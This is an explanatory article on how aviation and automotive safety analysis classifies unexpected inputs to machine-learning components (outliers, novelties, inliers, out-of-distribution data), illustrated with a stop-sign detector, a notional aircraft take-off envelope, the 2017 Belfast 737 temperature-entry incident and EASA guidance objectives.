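# Novelties, outliers and out-of-distribution inputs in the safety analysis of machine learning

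## Operating envelopes, training data and three kinds of unexpected input

Novelties, outliers and out-of-distribution inputs are three kinds of unexpected input to a machine-learning system. Such a system learns its behaviour from examples rather than rules written by an engineer, so nobody can tell from its program how it will handle an input that its developers did not plan for. Safety analysts therefore classify these inputs by how they depart from the plan. An outlier breaks a written limit on the conditions of use. A novelty is within every written limit, but shows that the list of limits is missing an entry. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training examples. Engineers developed these distinctions mainly in aviation, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) defined all three terms in its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue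 2*. Machine-learning researchers use the same words differently, often as near-synonyms.

An invented example shows each of the three kinds of unexpected input. A car has a camera and a trained stop-sign detector. The supplier specifies the detector for speeds of 0 to 60 km/h, light at the camera of 1,000 to 100,000 lux (roughly an overcast day to full sun), and rain of no more than 5 mm an hour. The training pictures come from test cars that drove around one city for one summer, at all hours of daylight.

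Suppose the car runs into a cloudburst of 12 mm an hour. The rainfall is over its limit, so the input is an outlier, and a rain sensor is enough to detect it. On a dry evening, the car is doing 40 km/h at 20,000 lux with the sun directly behind the stop sign, and the camera records a dark shape in white glare. This picture is a novelty, because it is within all three limits in the specification but would have been ruled out by any sensible limit on the angle between the camera's axis and the sun, which the specification should have included. In January the owner drives to the mountains, where the road is dry and bright and snow lies on the verges. This drive is within every limit the specification has or should have, because the supplier would want the detector to work here. But the training pictures came from a city in summer, so the mountain pictures are out of distribution, although the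 detector may well find every sign in them.

### What an operating envelope is

The supplier's three lines are a small operating envelope, the written set of conditions within which developers design a machine-learning component to work. Regulators and standards bodies call it an operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry. Each measured or described condition in it, such as rainfall, is an envelope parameter. EASA's definition of the envelope includes the parameters, the range and distribution of their values, and the dependencies between them.

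The word "distribution" in that definition refers to how often conditions occur. If the supplier designed for rain on one day in ten and the car moves to a place where it rains daily, no single picture is an outlier, but the pattern of use no longer matches the design. Dependencies matter because the range of one parameter can change with the value of another. The supplier might permit 60 km/h on a dry road but only 40 km/h once the rain exceeds 2 mm an hour. A car doing 55 km/h in rain of 4 mm an hour is then inside both outer ranges but outside the envelope. Geometrically, n separate ranges form an n-dimensional box, and the dependencies remove parts of it.

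Developers start from the operational domain, the operating conditions for which engineers design the whole system, and refine it into an envelope for the component. The stop-sign car has to drive at night and in heavy rain, when its driver can use the headlights and look for signs, but its detector does not have to work in those conditions. Under EASA's guidance, refinement can add parameters that matter little for the whole system but can strongly affect a model whose inputs are pixels, such as brightness, contrast or the blur from a vibrating camera mount. It can also narrow a range, for instance to milder weather than the aircraft itself has to withstand. In exceptional cases it can widen a range so that the model performs better within the part that matters. Developers repeat the refinement as they learn how the model performs, and may stop once the model meets its performance requirements.

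*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the same descent layer by layer, with a separate envelope for the component and for each model inside it. It sorts the parameters into environmental (weather, dust, light), operational (altitude, speed, pitch) and system health. An outsider would probably forget system health, which determines whether the component must keep working with a failed sensor or a worn part. For the stop-sign car, that would include a scratched lens.

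There is much less agreement on how to find the right parameters than on what to do with them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure for defining the operational domain and the envelope. The stated reason is that developers have no further guidance on these concepts, although both are central to learning assurance. Learning assurance is the set of planned activities that give evidence that a trained model behaves as intended. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, attribute the difficulty mostly to dependencies between parameters. Experts can often state the range of a single parameter, but its links with others are "almost impossible to define beforehand" when they arise through something like the weather.

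In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) consider road traffic. A description of one intersection can list lanes, signs, traffic participants, illumination, and the colour and texture of everything in view, and the combinations eventually become practically infinite. They conclude that nobody can determine the full set of relevant properties, so the envelope can only be a coarse description. If they are right, novelties will always be possible, and finding one does not by itself show that the developer was careless.

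### How the envelope differs from the training set

An operating envelope specifies conditions, and a single point in it (40 km/h, 20,000 lux, no rain) corresponds to more pictures than anyone could ever take. A training set contains only a finite number of them, and these pictures also have features that the envelope does not mention, such as the absence of snow, the style of the city's street furniture and the colour cast of one make of camera.

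For this reason, Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of conditions in the world as people describe them, such as weather, road features and traffic, from the distribution of raw sensor values, such as pixels. For each, they also distinguish the population, meaning what actually occurs where the car will drive, from the sample that developers hold. Because developers have only the sample, their measurements are estimates, and the way they gathered the data can bias them.

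In EASA's scheme the envelope comes first and guides the selection and collection of data. A data set is representative when its key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the inputs in the intended application. Christensen and colleagues reverse the order and build the envelope out of recorded data. Each recorded operating condition becomes an anchor point, and a new condition x gets an affinity αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 to each anchor, which falls off with distance. The method combines these as

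α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and counts x as inside if α(x) reaches a threshold. Two anchors with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Where developers also have examples of conditions that belong outside, the method shrinks the nearest anchors' reach until the affinity of each such example is below a lower bound.

This can capture dependencies that no expert wrote down, but only among the parameters that were recorded. If the test cars logged speed, light and rain but not the position of the sun, the glare picture lies among the good anchors and gets a high affinity. The paper uses "out-of-distribution" for points explicitly outside the envelope, which EASA calls outliers.

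### The definitions

EASA gives its definitions in a glossary annexed to Issue 02. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August 2026, so the wording may change.

An outlier is data "outside the range of at least one AI/ML constituent ODD parameter", where the constituent is the component that contains the model. A novelty is data that falls inside the ODD according to its existing parameters but "should have been considered outside the ODD", because a correct description would have included at least one more parameter that excluded it. EASA says novelties generally result from poor characterisation of the ODD. Out-of-distribution data comes from a different distribution than the training set. According to the glossary, this is likely when someone gathered the data on another occasion, perhaps in other surroundings or circumstances.

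Out-of-sample data is data that the developers did not use and that the model processes in operation. In-sample data consists mainly of the training set, which establishes the model's behaviour, the validation set, which developers use to tune its settings, and the test set, which they use to measure its performance. Kaakai and colleagues define out-of-sample data more narrowly, as unused data that the model *has to* process and on which one can reasonably expect it to do well. Their definition is more useful because it distinguishes inputs the model is required to handle from those it merely receives.

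An inlier is a wrong value that happens to fall inside the envelope. The regulator's example is a temperature given in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. In the stop-sign car, a speedometer feed that switched to miles per hour would report a true 80 km/h as 50, which is under the limit of 60. Inliers and novelties both pass every check, but a novelty involves no wrong value. Its problem is that the input includes too few values.

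Nominal data is data inside the envelope that is not an inlier, a singular point (where the mathematics is not well-behaved), an edge case (a rare value of one parameter) or a corner case (rare values of two or more at once). This definition does not exclude novelties, so, read literally, it makes the glare picture nominal data. Kaakai and colleagues accept the same consequence for their own example of a novelty, an input that is invalid for the operating context "but is nonetheless *Nominal*". This is awkward but hard to avoid, because when the picture arrives, the envelope has no parameter that distinguishes it from a good one.

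Machine-learning research draws these distinctions differently. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, a 2025 review, groups novelty detection, outlier detection, anomaly detection and two related tasks under generalised out-of-distribution detection. Researchers also disagree about what counts as out-of-distribution. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that some count only samples of entirely new classes, while others include changes of style or context in familiar ones. A covariate shift changes how inputs look, as the snow on the verges does, while a semantic shift changes what they contain. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which the builders of many detection data sets did not foresee, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

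### The three terms in symbols

Let an input x have parameter values t₁(x), …, tₙ(x), one for each envelope parameter, and let R₁, …, Rₙ be the permitted ranges. Where parameters depend on one another, Rᵢ is the range that applies given the other values. Let P be the distribution that the training data came from. Then:

- x is an outlier if tᵢ(x) lies outside Rᵢ for at least one i.
- x is a novelty if tᵢ(x) lies inside Rᵢ for every i from 1 to n, but there is a missing parameter tₙ₊₁, with a correct range Rₙ₊₁, such that tₙ₊₁(x) lies outside Rₙ₊₁.
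- x is out of distribution if it came from a distribution Q that differs from P.

Whether an input is an outlier depends on the set of ranges it is compared with. If the rain limit is raised from 5 to 15 mm, the cloudburst picture is no longer an outlier, even though the weather and the model are unchanged. The same picture can also be an outlier for the detector but not for the car, whose operational domain includes heavy rain.

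Whether an input is a novelty depends on the completeness of a document and, above all, on what "correct" means. For any picture, someone could make up a parameter that excludes it, such as the minute at which the camera took it, so without a standard for the correct range every input would be a novelty. The standard has to come from the component's function. Glare meets it because the camera does not record enough of the sign for the detector to do its job, but snow on the verge does not meet it. Some cases will fall in between, and two competent engineers may disagree about them.

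An input also stops counting as a novelty once the missing parameter is discovered. After the supplier adds the sun's angle to the envelope, the next glare picture is an outlier. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor in operation may be unable to detect novelties at all, because developers would have made the relevant feature a parameter if it had been detectable. They also describe the opposite case, an outlier that should have been nominal and would have been if the envelope had one more parameter. But adding a parameter with its own range can only shrink the envelope. For the new parameter to let an input back in, an existing range has to depend on it, as when the supplier permits 8 mm of rain for cars whose camera looks through the wiped part of the windscreen.

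The definition of an out-of-distribution input mentions no property of x. It refers only to where x came from, and the very same file could have come from P or from Q. A developer can still score a single picture against P, that is, compute how typical it is of the training data. But write p(x) and q(x) for the probability of the picture under each distribution, and w for the share of incoming pictures that come from Q. The probability that this picture came from Q is

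w·q(x) / (w·q(x) + (1 − w)·p(x)).

At best, the score gives p(x), but not q(x) or w. The developer usually knows neither of these, because nobody has sampled from the source Q.

Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose a runtime monitor (a mechanism that checks a model's inputs, internal values or outputs during operation and can reject a case) flags 1% of pictures from P and 60% of those from Q, and that 2% of all pictures come from Q. Out of 10,000 pictures, it flags 120 of the 200 from Q and 98 of the 9,800 from P, so a flagged picture has a 55% chance of having come from Q. If only 0.2% of pictures come from Q, the same monitor with the same threshold flags 12 from Q and about 100 from P, and the chance falls to 11%.

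A better monitor would improve these figures without removing the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) treats detection as the task of telling two distributions apart, and notes that a perfect rule is impossible in general when their supports overlap, meaning that some inputs can arise under both. For example, a winter picture of a grey mountain road with the snow just out of frame could also have been taken in August. A picture that could never occur under P would certainly be from the other distribution, but developers know P only through a finite sample, so they can rarely be sure that they have such a picture. It is easier to detect a change across a batch. If 300 of a day's 1,000 pictures show snow, developers can conclude that the source has changed without deciding which distribution any particular picture came from.

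### How the categories overlap

The definitions refer to different things, so an input can fall under more than one of them. The table uses the stop-sign car as its example, with the summer drives in the city as P.

| | From P | From Q |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope, no parameter missing | A fresh picture of a sign in the same city, the same summer | A sign in the mountains in January, with snow on the verges |
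| Novelty | A sign against the low sun, a glare that the test cars also met | A sign through a film of frost on the windscreen |
| Outlier | A sign in a 12 mm cloudburst like one that the test cars drove through | A sign at night in another country |

The table has no row for an input that is both a novelty and an outlier, because one version of an envelope cannot both contain and exclude the same input. EASA counts a novelty that is already outside the envelope as an outlier.

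Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that the envelope and the training distribution are in theory unrelated, so out-of-distribution inputs may lie inside the envelope and in-distribution inputs outside it. But they draw the training distribution as a region within the envelope, because developers generally collect data to represent an envelope they have already specified. They reserve the term "OOD threat" for inputs inside the envelope but outside the training distribution. In the table, this covers the January mountains and the frost but not the foreign night. The restriction is useful for designing monitors because each one then has a different function. It is narrower than EASA's definition, under which the night picture is also out of distribution.

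They assume that developers can keep the training data inside the envelope, which is true for outliers. The test cars logged rainfall, so the supplier can delete every picture taken in rain above 5 mm an hour, and the cloudburst then no longer belongs to P. The supplier cannot do the same with the glare, because nobody logged the angle of the sun. Those pictures stay in the training set, so a monitor that compares new inputs with the training data will let glare through. A novelty from P is therefore the hardest case in the table for either kind of check, because its parameter values are all in range and it resembles the training data.

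### Why "never seen" is not a fault

Every picture the detector processes on the road is new to it. Even in the same city and the same summer as the training pictures, the car will not take a picture that matches any of them pixel for pixel. If unfamiliarity in this sense were a defect, no trained model could be useful.

Developers assert that a trained model generalises. EASA defines generalisation capability as the ability to produce models that perform well on unseen operational data, and specifies that "unseen data" here comes from the same distribution as the training set. The assertion is therefore that the model's expected error over P is small. Developers can estimate this error with a test set that comes from P and was kept out of training. If the detector gets 100 of 10,000 test pictures wrong, its error rate over P is about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. The estimate also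 covers pictures from P that nobody has taken yet. It does not measure the error rate over Q, which may be higher, the same, or occasionally lower.

The evidence therefore covers out-of-sample pictures from P but not out-of-distribution pictures. This lack of evidence does not mean that the network will fail on them. Abrecht and colleagues discuss a road sign that orders a stop but is unlike any in the training data. The network may not recognise it, and the car may drive on. The network may also mistake it for another sign that orders a stop, in which case the car responds correctly despite the wrong classification. They add that a network can be correct on an input it has not seen before, but that a steady supply of such inputs makes errors more likely.

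*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports experimental support for the milder view. The researchers looked for outliers among the internal vectors into which a classifier encodes its inputs, and concluded that data can be "in-task" for a model without being in the distribution of its training set. They then searched those vectors for a geometric relationship or a statistic that would explain this behaviour, but had not found one when they wrote the paper. A developer therefore knows that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless but has no general way to identify them.

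Models also make errors on in-distribution inputs. An error rate of 1% over P means that, on average, the model gets one in-distribution picture in a hundred wrong, even though nothing about the picture's origin is unusual. Dario and colleagues therefore treat out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting a model's mistakes, and they deal separately with model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular trained model is correct. A monitor that rejected exactly the out-of-distribution pictures would switch off the stop-sign detector in the mountains, where it may be working well, and would let through all its errors in the city.

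## The aircraft take-off envelope

Kaakai and colleagues wrote their paper as part of the work of a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish technical standards for aviation. They intended their data categories as reference terms for the committee's planned standard on machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, and EASA has adopted similar definitions. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues write in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) that the draft standard classifies non-nominal data into outliers, edge and corner cases, singularities and novelties.

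The standard is still a draft, and its target publication date has moved from June 2026, in the committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), to 31 December 2026, on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers will not be able to use that issue above assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels.

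The paper illustrates the categories with an aircraft's take-off, reduced to two numbers, altitude and speed. It describes the envelope as notional. Some of the envelope's figures are physically impossible, as a short calculation below shows, but the example is small enough for a reader to work out the label of every point.

### Three nested envelopes

A flight envelope is the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft should be able to fly. The paper gives speed as a Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed relative to the surrounding air divided by the local speed of sound. The full envelope is the operational domain. Its lowest part is the take-off regime, which the authors assign to a subsystem that contains a machine-learning component. They don't specify what the component does, apart from briefly mentioning flight control values.

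The component's envelope has two parameters:

0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4

−1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft

The lower altitude limit allows for airfields below sea level, such as the one beside the Dead Sea. The upper limits of 15,000 ft and Mach 0.4 imply that "take-off" includes the first part of the climb. There are no runways at 15,000 ft, and Mach 0.4 at sea level in standard conditions is about 265 knots, far faster than an airliner leaves the ground.

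The authors draw the envelope as a pentagon rather than the full rectangle formed by the two ranges, because the parameters depend on each other. Near the top, the lowest permitted speed rises with altitude. An aircraft at Mach 0 is standing on the ground and cannot be on a runway at 15,000 ft, so the corner that combines Mach 0 with 15,000 ft is outside the envelope.

The authors then suppose that there is too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model. They restrict the model to altitudes of 0 ft and above but leave the component's limit at −1,300 ft. The component then needs another way to handle take-offs from below sea level, such as a conventional formula.

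*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. Each parameter is sampled at 25 moments, two per second. The model's envelope can be narrower than the range of the incoming signals, either because the data are too sparse in some region or because the model performs poorly there. Written rules compare the inputs with the envelope and mark the model's output as valid or invalid.

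The last envelope in the take-off example comes from experience. Cargo aircraft and others with high maximum take-off weights can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If such aircraft use the component, it will encounter speeds up to, say, Mach 0.5. The paper calls this larger region the envelope as operated. It contains the envelope as specified, which in turn contains the model's envelope.

### One point, several labels

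Every point in the drawing has a label for each envelope, and these labels often differ. The labels below come from the paper or follow from its definitions. Mach 0.45 at 5,000 ft is an example added here to illustrate the region that the specification left out.

| Mach and altitude | Model's envelope | Component's envelope as specified | Component's envelope as operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal | Nominal |
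| 0.4 at 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.45 at 5,000 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Nominal |
| 0.5 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Corner case |
| 0 at 15,000 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Outlier |

Here an edge case has one parameter at the limit of its range, and a corner case has two or more. The paper's definition of a corner case is looser, requiring only "at least one" parameter at an extreme. That would make every edge case a corner case too, but the authors treat the categories as disjoint, and their examples fit the stricter definition.

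The most useful row is Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft. This input is an outlier for the model because it is 1,300 ft below the model's lowest permitted altitude, but it is a legitimate condition at the corner of the component's envelope, where passengers would expect the component to work. The authors therefore require the component to receive and process the input without passing it to the model. In their set notation, the data a component has to handle is the union of the data its model should process and the data it should not.

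An engineer who finds the word "outlier" in a flight log therefore needs to know which envelope it refers to. An outlier at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 ft means that the component has passed the case to its backup, as designed. An outlier at Mach 0.45 and 5,000 ft means that either someone has used the component in an aircraft it was not built for, or the specification is wrong.

### The missing temperature

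The paper's example of a novelty is the point at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft. Both values are well within the model's envelope, but the model gives the response suited to Mach 0.225 at the same altitude. The authors explain that the envelope has no parameter for air temperature. In warmer air, the same speed gives a lower Mach number, so the model receives a value that looks ordinary but is wrong for the circumstances. The omission starts in the aircraft's flight envelope, which also has only altitude and speed, and the component and the model inherit it.

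The direction of this effect is right if the aircraft's true airspeed stays the same. Mach number is M = V/a, where V is true airspeed and a is the speed of sound, and a = √(γRT), where T is the temperature in kelvin and γ and R are constants for air. If the temperature changes from T₁ to T₂ at constant V, then

M₂/M₁ = √(T₁/T₂), and so T₂/T₁ = (M₁/M₂)².

A fall from 0.3 to 0.225 requires a temperature ratio of (0.3/0.225)² = 1.78, so the air would have to be 78% hotter in kelvin. In the standard atmosphere, the reference profile that aviation uses, the temperature at 14,000 ft is about 260 K, or −13 °C. The warm air would be at about 463 K, or 190 °C.

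A realistic hot day is 30 K above standard, which at 14,000 ft means about 290 K, or 17 °C. At the same true airspeed of about 189 knots, Mach 0.3 on a standard day becomes 0.3 × √(260.4/290.4) = 0.284 on the hot day. The shift of 0.016 is 4% of the model's Mach range, compared with 19% using the paper's figures. A 4% shift might hardly change a smooth control value, but it would flip a decision with a threshold at Mach 0.29.

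There is also a difficulty with holding true airspeed constant. Pilots take off by indicated airspeed, which instruments derive from the pressure of the oncoming air. That pressure is approximately

q = ½ρV² = ½γpM²,

where ρ is the density of the air and p its static pressure. Temperature cancels out of the last expression. An altimeter also works from p, so two aircraft with the same altimeter reading and the same indicated airspeed have the same Mach number, whatever the weather. An aircraft that follows its usual indicated speeds on a hot day would not show the drop in Mach number that the authors describe.

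Temperature still belongs in the envelope because it affects how the aircraft accelerates. At 14,000 ft, with the same Mach number and pressure, air that is 30 K warmer raises true airspeed by 5.6% and kinetic energy by 11.5%. The engines have to supply that extra energy, and they generally produce less thrust in hot air, so the aircraft needs more distance to reach the speed. A model that predicts or controls anything related to acceleration could therefore be wrong. This novelty is harder to detect than the paper's because the two inputs are the same as on a cold day.

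Another possible cause mentioned in the paper is that developers may have implicitly assumed the aircraft would operate in the same environment where they collected the data. If every training record came from cool air, the hot take-off is out of distribution as well as a novelty. If the records included hot days but the model never received the temperature, the hot take-off is a novelty from the training distribution, and the model will tend to learn a compromise that is slightly wrong on both cold and hot days.

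### A wrong value inside the envelope

In the example, the record of an aircraft at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 ft starts as an outlier. It is 5,000 ft above the take-off envelope, so any range check would reject it. A scaling error during data preparation then changes the altitude to 2,000 ft, which makes the record an inlier in the middle of the permitted region.

The harm depends on when the error happens. If it happens while developers prepare the training data, the record pairs an altitude of 2,000 ft with a response that was right for 20,000 ft, and the model may learn to give a high-altitude response close to the ground. This is the consequence the paper describes. If the same error happens in flight, the model receives 2,000 ft when the aircraft is at 20,000 ft and gives the low-altitude response. The training error affects every aircraft that carries the model, whereas the in-flight error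 affects one aircraft and leaves the model itself sound.

The two errors also need different remedies. A second altimeter would expose the in-flight error but not a mistake made in a database months earlier. Developers could find the database mistake by checking the sequence of records, since no aircraft goes from 19,900 ft to 2,000 ft and back to 20,100 ft in three seconds.

A wrong value of this sort caused a serious incident at Belfast International Airport on 21 July 2017, although the system involved used no machine learning. The crew of a Boeing 737 entered an outside air temperature of −52 °C into the flight management computer, which calculates the engine setting for take-off. The real temperature was 16 °C. According to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-86J, C-FWGH* (2018), the engines delivered only 60% of their maximum rated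 thrust, and the aircraft left the ground at the very end of the runway and hit an approach light 29 m beyond it. Nobody was hurt, but the investigators thought that an engine failure at a critical moment could have been catastrophic.

The crew had entered −47 °C before a delay changed their calculation. A range check with a lower limit of −50 °C would have rejected the second entry but accepted the first, although both were absurd for Belfast in July. The AAIB found that a later version of the software, already available at the time, would have alerted the crew because it compared the typed temperature with the one the aircraft sensed. The pilots had calculated the take-off correctly on their tablets, but the tablets did not display the engine fan speed, so the pilots could not compare it with the flight computer's figure.

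The investigators also explain why safety margins are a poor defence against typing errors. Take-off calculations include margins for normal variation in performance, but a typing error can be any size, so no margin is sure to absorb it.

The obvious repair for the take-off novelty is to add temperature to the envelope, but the temperature value can itself be wrong. At Belfast, temperature was already an input to the flight computer, and the aircraft nearly crashed because the value was incorrect. Any parameter that developers add to prevent a novelty can be an inlier, wrong but within the accepted range, so it needs an independent source to check it against.

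### Why the responses differ

Most of the paper's practical content is in two tables, which list for each kind of data its possible effects, the requirements that follow, changes to the system's architecture, and learning assurance activities. The authors present the entries as examples, not a complete list. For the three kinds of anomaly, they come to roughly this:

| | Novelty | Outlier for the model | Inlier |
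|---|---|---|---|
| Possible effect | Wrong response or malfunction | Malfunction | Wrong response or malfunction |
| Requirement | Exclude from training data | Exclude from training data; the model must not receive it | Exclude from training data |
| Architecture | Monitor, mask or replace the model's output; protect the flight envelope; switch to a backup | Flag, filter or replace the input; send it to an alternative function | Cross-check dissimilar inputs |
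| Learning assurance, besides careful data selection | Identify the envelope's parameters | Analyse outliers and revise the envelope if necessary | None listed |

An outlier is recognisable from the input alone, before the model runs. If the altitude is −1,300 ft, the component can detect that it is below 0 ft and use the conventional formula instead of the model. If the input is also outside the component's envelope, the surrounding subsystem has to detect this and hand the task to something that does not use machine learning.

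A novelty passes that comparison, so the model runs and produces a response. The remaining safeguards are downstream of the model. Output range monitoring rejects a response that no correct model would give. Envelope protection stops the aircraft from entering a dangerous state, whatever instruction led there. Both act on the effect, so they can work even if nobody knows that temperature was the cause.

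Neither would reliably protect against the novelty in the paper's own example. The model's response to Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft is the correct response to Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft, so by construction it is an ordinary value that a range monitor has to accept. According to the paper, output monitoring helps only where the response violates a range. In the take-off example, nearly all the protection would have to come from someone thinking of temperature at the design stage.

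Cross-checking detects inliers because a second measurement of the same quantity disagrees with the first. It does not detect the novelty, because two accurate altimeters would still agree with each other on the hottest day of the year, as would two accurate Mach meters.

The requirement to exclude all three from the training data has the same problem here as it did with the glare pictures. Developers can delete every record below 0 ft, but they must know that temperature matters before they can delete the hot-day records.

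The scheme has no separate column for out-of-distribution inputs. The authors recommend "OOD detection" for outliers, but they use the term to mean detecting inputs outside an envelope, and they never spell out the abbreviation. The safeguard closest to the statistical sense is "distribution drift monitoring", which they list for nominal data that the developers did not use. If a model is trained on take-offs in northern Europe and then used in the Andes, the scheme classes its inputs as nominal as long as they are inside every limit and no parameter is missing.

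In the helicopter project, Valot and colleagues treat checking the envelope and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as separate problems. They put the envelope rules inside the machine-learning component and the out-of-distribution detector, itself a trained model, elsewhere in the system. They did this partly because the detector learns without labelled examples, which the draft standard does not yet cover. In future work, they would develop the detector together with the weight estimator and put both models in one component, because both need the same normalisation of their input data.

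### Outliers that belong inside

Suppose the input check rejects a cargo aircraft's data at Mach 0.45. Kaakai and colleagues say the designers may have meant the component only for other aircraft, in which case the limit is correct and the operator should not be using the component on a cargo aircraft. Alternatively, the requirements may have wrongly left out cargo aircraft, which would make the limit wrong. The data point is the same in both cases, so someone has to find out what the component was intended for.

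This is the purpose of the feedback step in the paper's table. Engineers analyse the outliers found in service and update the envelopes if a region is missing. The authors attribute such gaps to an error in the requirements, deficient data collection or lack of knowledge. A check that discards an input without recording it protects the flight but leaves engineers nothing to analyse, so the component should store the inputs it rejects. The software in the helicopter project records data for in-service monitoring.

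The paper defines a mistaken outlier as one that would have been nominal if the envelope had at least one more parameter. Its cargo example fits this definition if take-off weight is added as a parameter, with a speed limit of Mach 0.4 for lighter aircraft and 0.5 for heavier ones. Raising the limit from Mach 0.4 to 0.5 for every aircraft would also make the outlier nominal, but the check would then accept light aircraft at Mach 0.45, which may be a sign of trouble in this phase.

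Applying a weight-dependent limit in flight also requires the component to have a value for the weight. No sensor measures weight on the helicopters that Valot and colleagues studied, and operators add up conservative figures for the airframe, crew, fuel and payload. The weight estimator is meant to replace that sum. A developer who used its output as an envelope parameter for another model would need to allow for its error, which averaged 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight on test data.

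Extending the component's envelope makes Mach 0.45 at 5,000 ft a legitimate input for the component, but the model's training data still includes nothing above Mach 0.4. The point remains an outlier for the model until the developers collect such data, retrain the model and test it again. Until then, the component has to handle the point by other means. For a novelty, the developers have to shrink the envelope instead. They can do this immediately and without retraining, but the component will then be available less often.

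### Whether a monitor could detect a novelty

Kaakai and colleagues warn that novelties "may not be detectable through operational monitoring", because developers would have made any detectable feature an envelope parameter, and the data would then be nominal rather than a novelty.

The conclusion that the data would be nominal conflicts with their own definition of a novelty as something that a correct envelope would have excluded. If the take-off envelope is given an upper temperature limit below 17 °C at 14,000 ft, the hot-day point becomes an outlier. It becomes nominal only if the developers also feed the temperature to the model and train it on hot days until it works there. The wording matters in practice because adding temperature as a limit lets the component reject the input, while adding it as a model input takes more development work and gives the component a larger envelope.

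A more serious problem is the premise that developers would have included any feature they could detect. The paper's own example contradicts it. Airliners carry sensors for outside air temperature, as the Belfast aircraft did, so the missing feature was detectable and someone must have left it out. A safer premise would be that developers include every detectable feature they have thought of.

Developers also leave out features on purpose. Cappi and colleagues, who apply the draft standard to a vision-based landing system, note that the list of parameters can grow too long to manage. The developers then look for dependencies among the parameters and reduce their number. A sensible reduction discards parameters that seem to follow from the rest. If a dependency later fails, the list lacks a parameter that it once included.

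Contrary to another assumption in the argument, a monitor can also detect something that has no name. It can measure how far an input is from the training data and raise an alarm without identifying what is unusual. Dario and colleagues rely on this when they look for inputs that are inside the envelope but outside the training distribution. Envelope parameters, however, do need names, because Cappi and colleagues require each one to have a recognised nomenclature and to be understandable by a human. So some features may be detectable but unsuitable as parameters, because nobody can say what they are. The traffic lights on a truck, discussed later, are a test of how well this kind of detection works in practice.

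A narrower claim does hold. If a novelty and a nominal input have exactly the same values for everything the monitor receives, the monitor must treat them alike, whatever its design. The take-off model receives only altitude and Mach number. If the pilot flies by indicated airspeed, a hot day and a cold day produce the same pair of values, so a monitor that receives only this pair cannot distinguish the two days.

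Most models receive more information than their envelope describes. A camera image contains millions of values, which brightness and contrast summarize only crudely, so a monitor with access to the image may detect something that those parameters miss. The helicopter estimator is in between, with 25 × 14 = 350 input values. If outside temperature were not among them, hot air might still show up as an unusual relation between engine power and speed over the 12 seconds of data. Whether a monitor can detect a novelty therefore depends mainly on what data it receives.

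A monitor can also receive signals that the model does not. After Belfast, the AAIB tried out a system that compares the aircraft's acceleration early in the take-off run with what it should be. The system would have alerted the crew while the aircraft was still slow enough to stop well before the end of the runway. It would not have shown that the temperature was wrong, but the crew could have stopped without knowing that. It would also respond to any other novelty that made the aircraft accelerate too slowly, whatever parameter was missing. No technical specification or certification standard for such a system existed when the AAIB reported, and it recommended that regulators develop both.

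Such an alarm does not establish that the input was a novelty. Slow acceleration might come from a wrong temperature, a dragging brake or a heavier load than the crew believed. Someone has to investigate afterwards and decide whether the envelope needs another parameter. According to the paper, developers usually discover novelties this way, or earlier, during testing and when they validate the envelope.

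Testing can miss novelties if developers look only at average errors. The helicopter estimator had 2,110 test samples, and its limit for the mean error was 3% of the maximum take-off weight. If one take-off in 1,000 were a novelty on which the estimate was wrong by 20%, the test set would contain about two of them. They would raise the mean error from 1.90% to 1.92%, still well below the limit. Engineers would be more likely to find the novelties if they sorted the individual errors by every signal that the aircraft recorded, including signals not used to define the envelope, and checked whether the large errors fell on hot days.

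## European aviation guidance and what it asks of developers

When engineers discover that an envelope lacks a parameter, someone has to decide what happens to the envelope, the model and the aircraft already in service. EASA spreads this work over numbered objectives in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. Each objective is a sentence about what "the applicant", the company seeking approval, should do. Many objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a method that applicants could use to meet them. These are the objectives that matter most for unexpected inputs:

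| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-02 | Write requirements for monitoring the envelope, detecting out-of-distribution inputs and recording data |
| DA-03 | Define the envelope's parameters and trace them to the operational domain |
| DA-07 | Validate the requirements, including the envelope's parameters |
| EXP-05 | Design the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs are within the envelope |
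| EXP-06 | Design the system so that it can monitor whether its outputs are within performance limits |
| EXP-09 | Provide the means to record and retrieve data that explain the system's behaviour |
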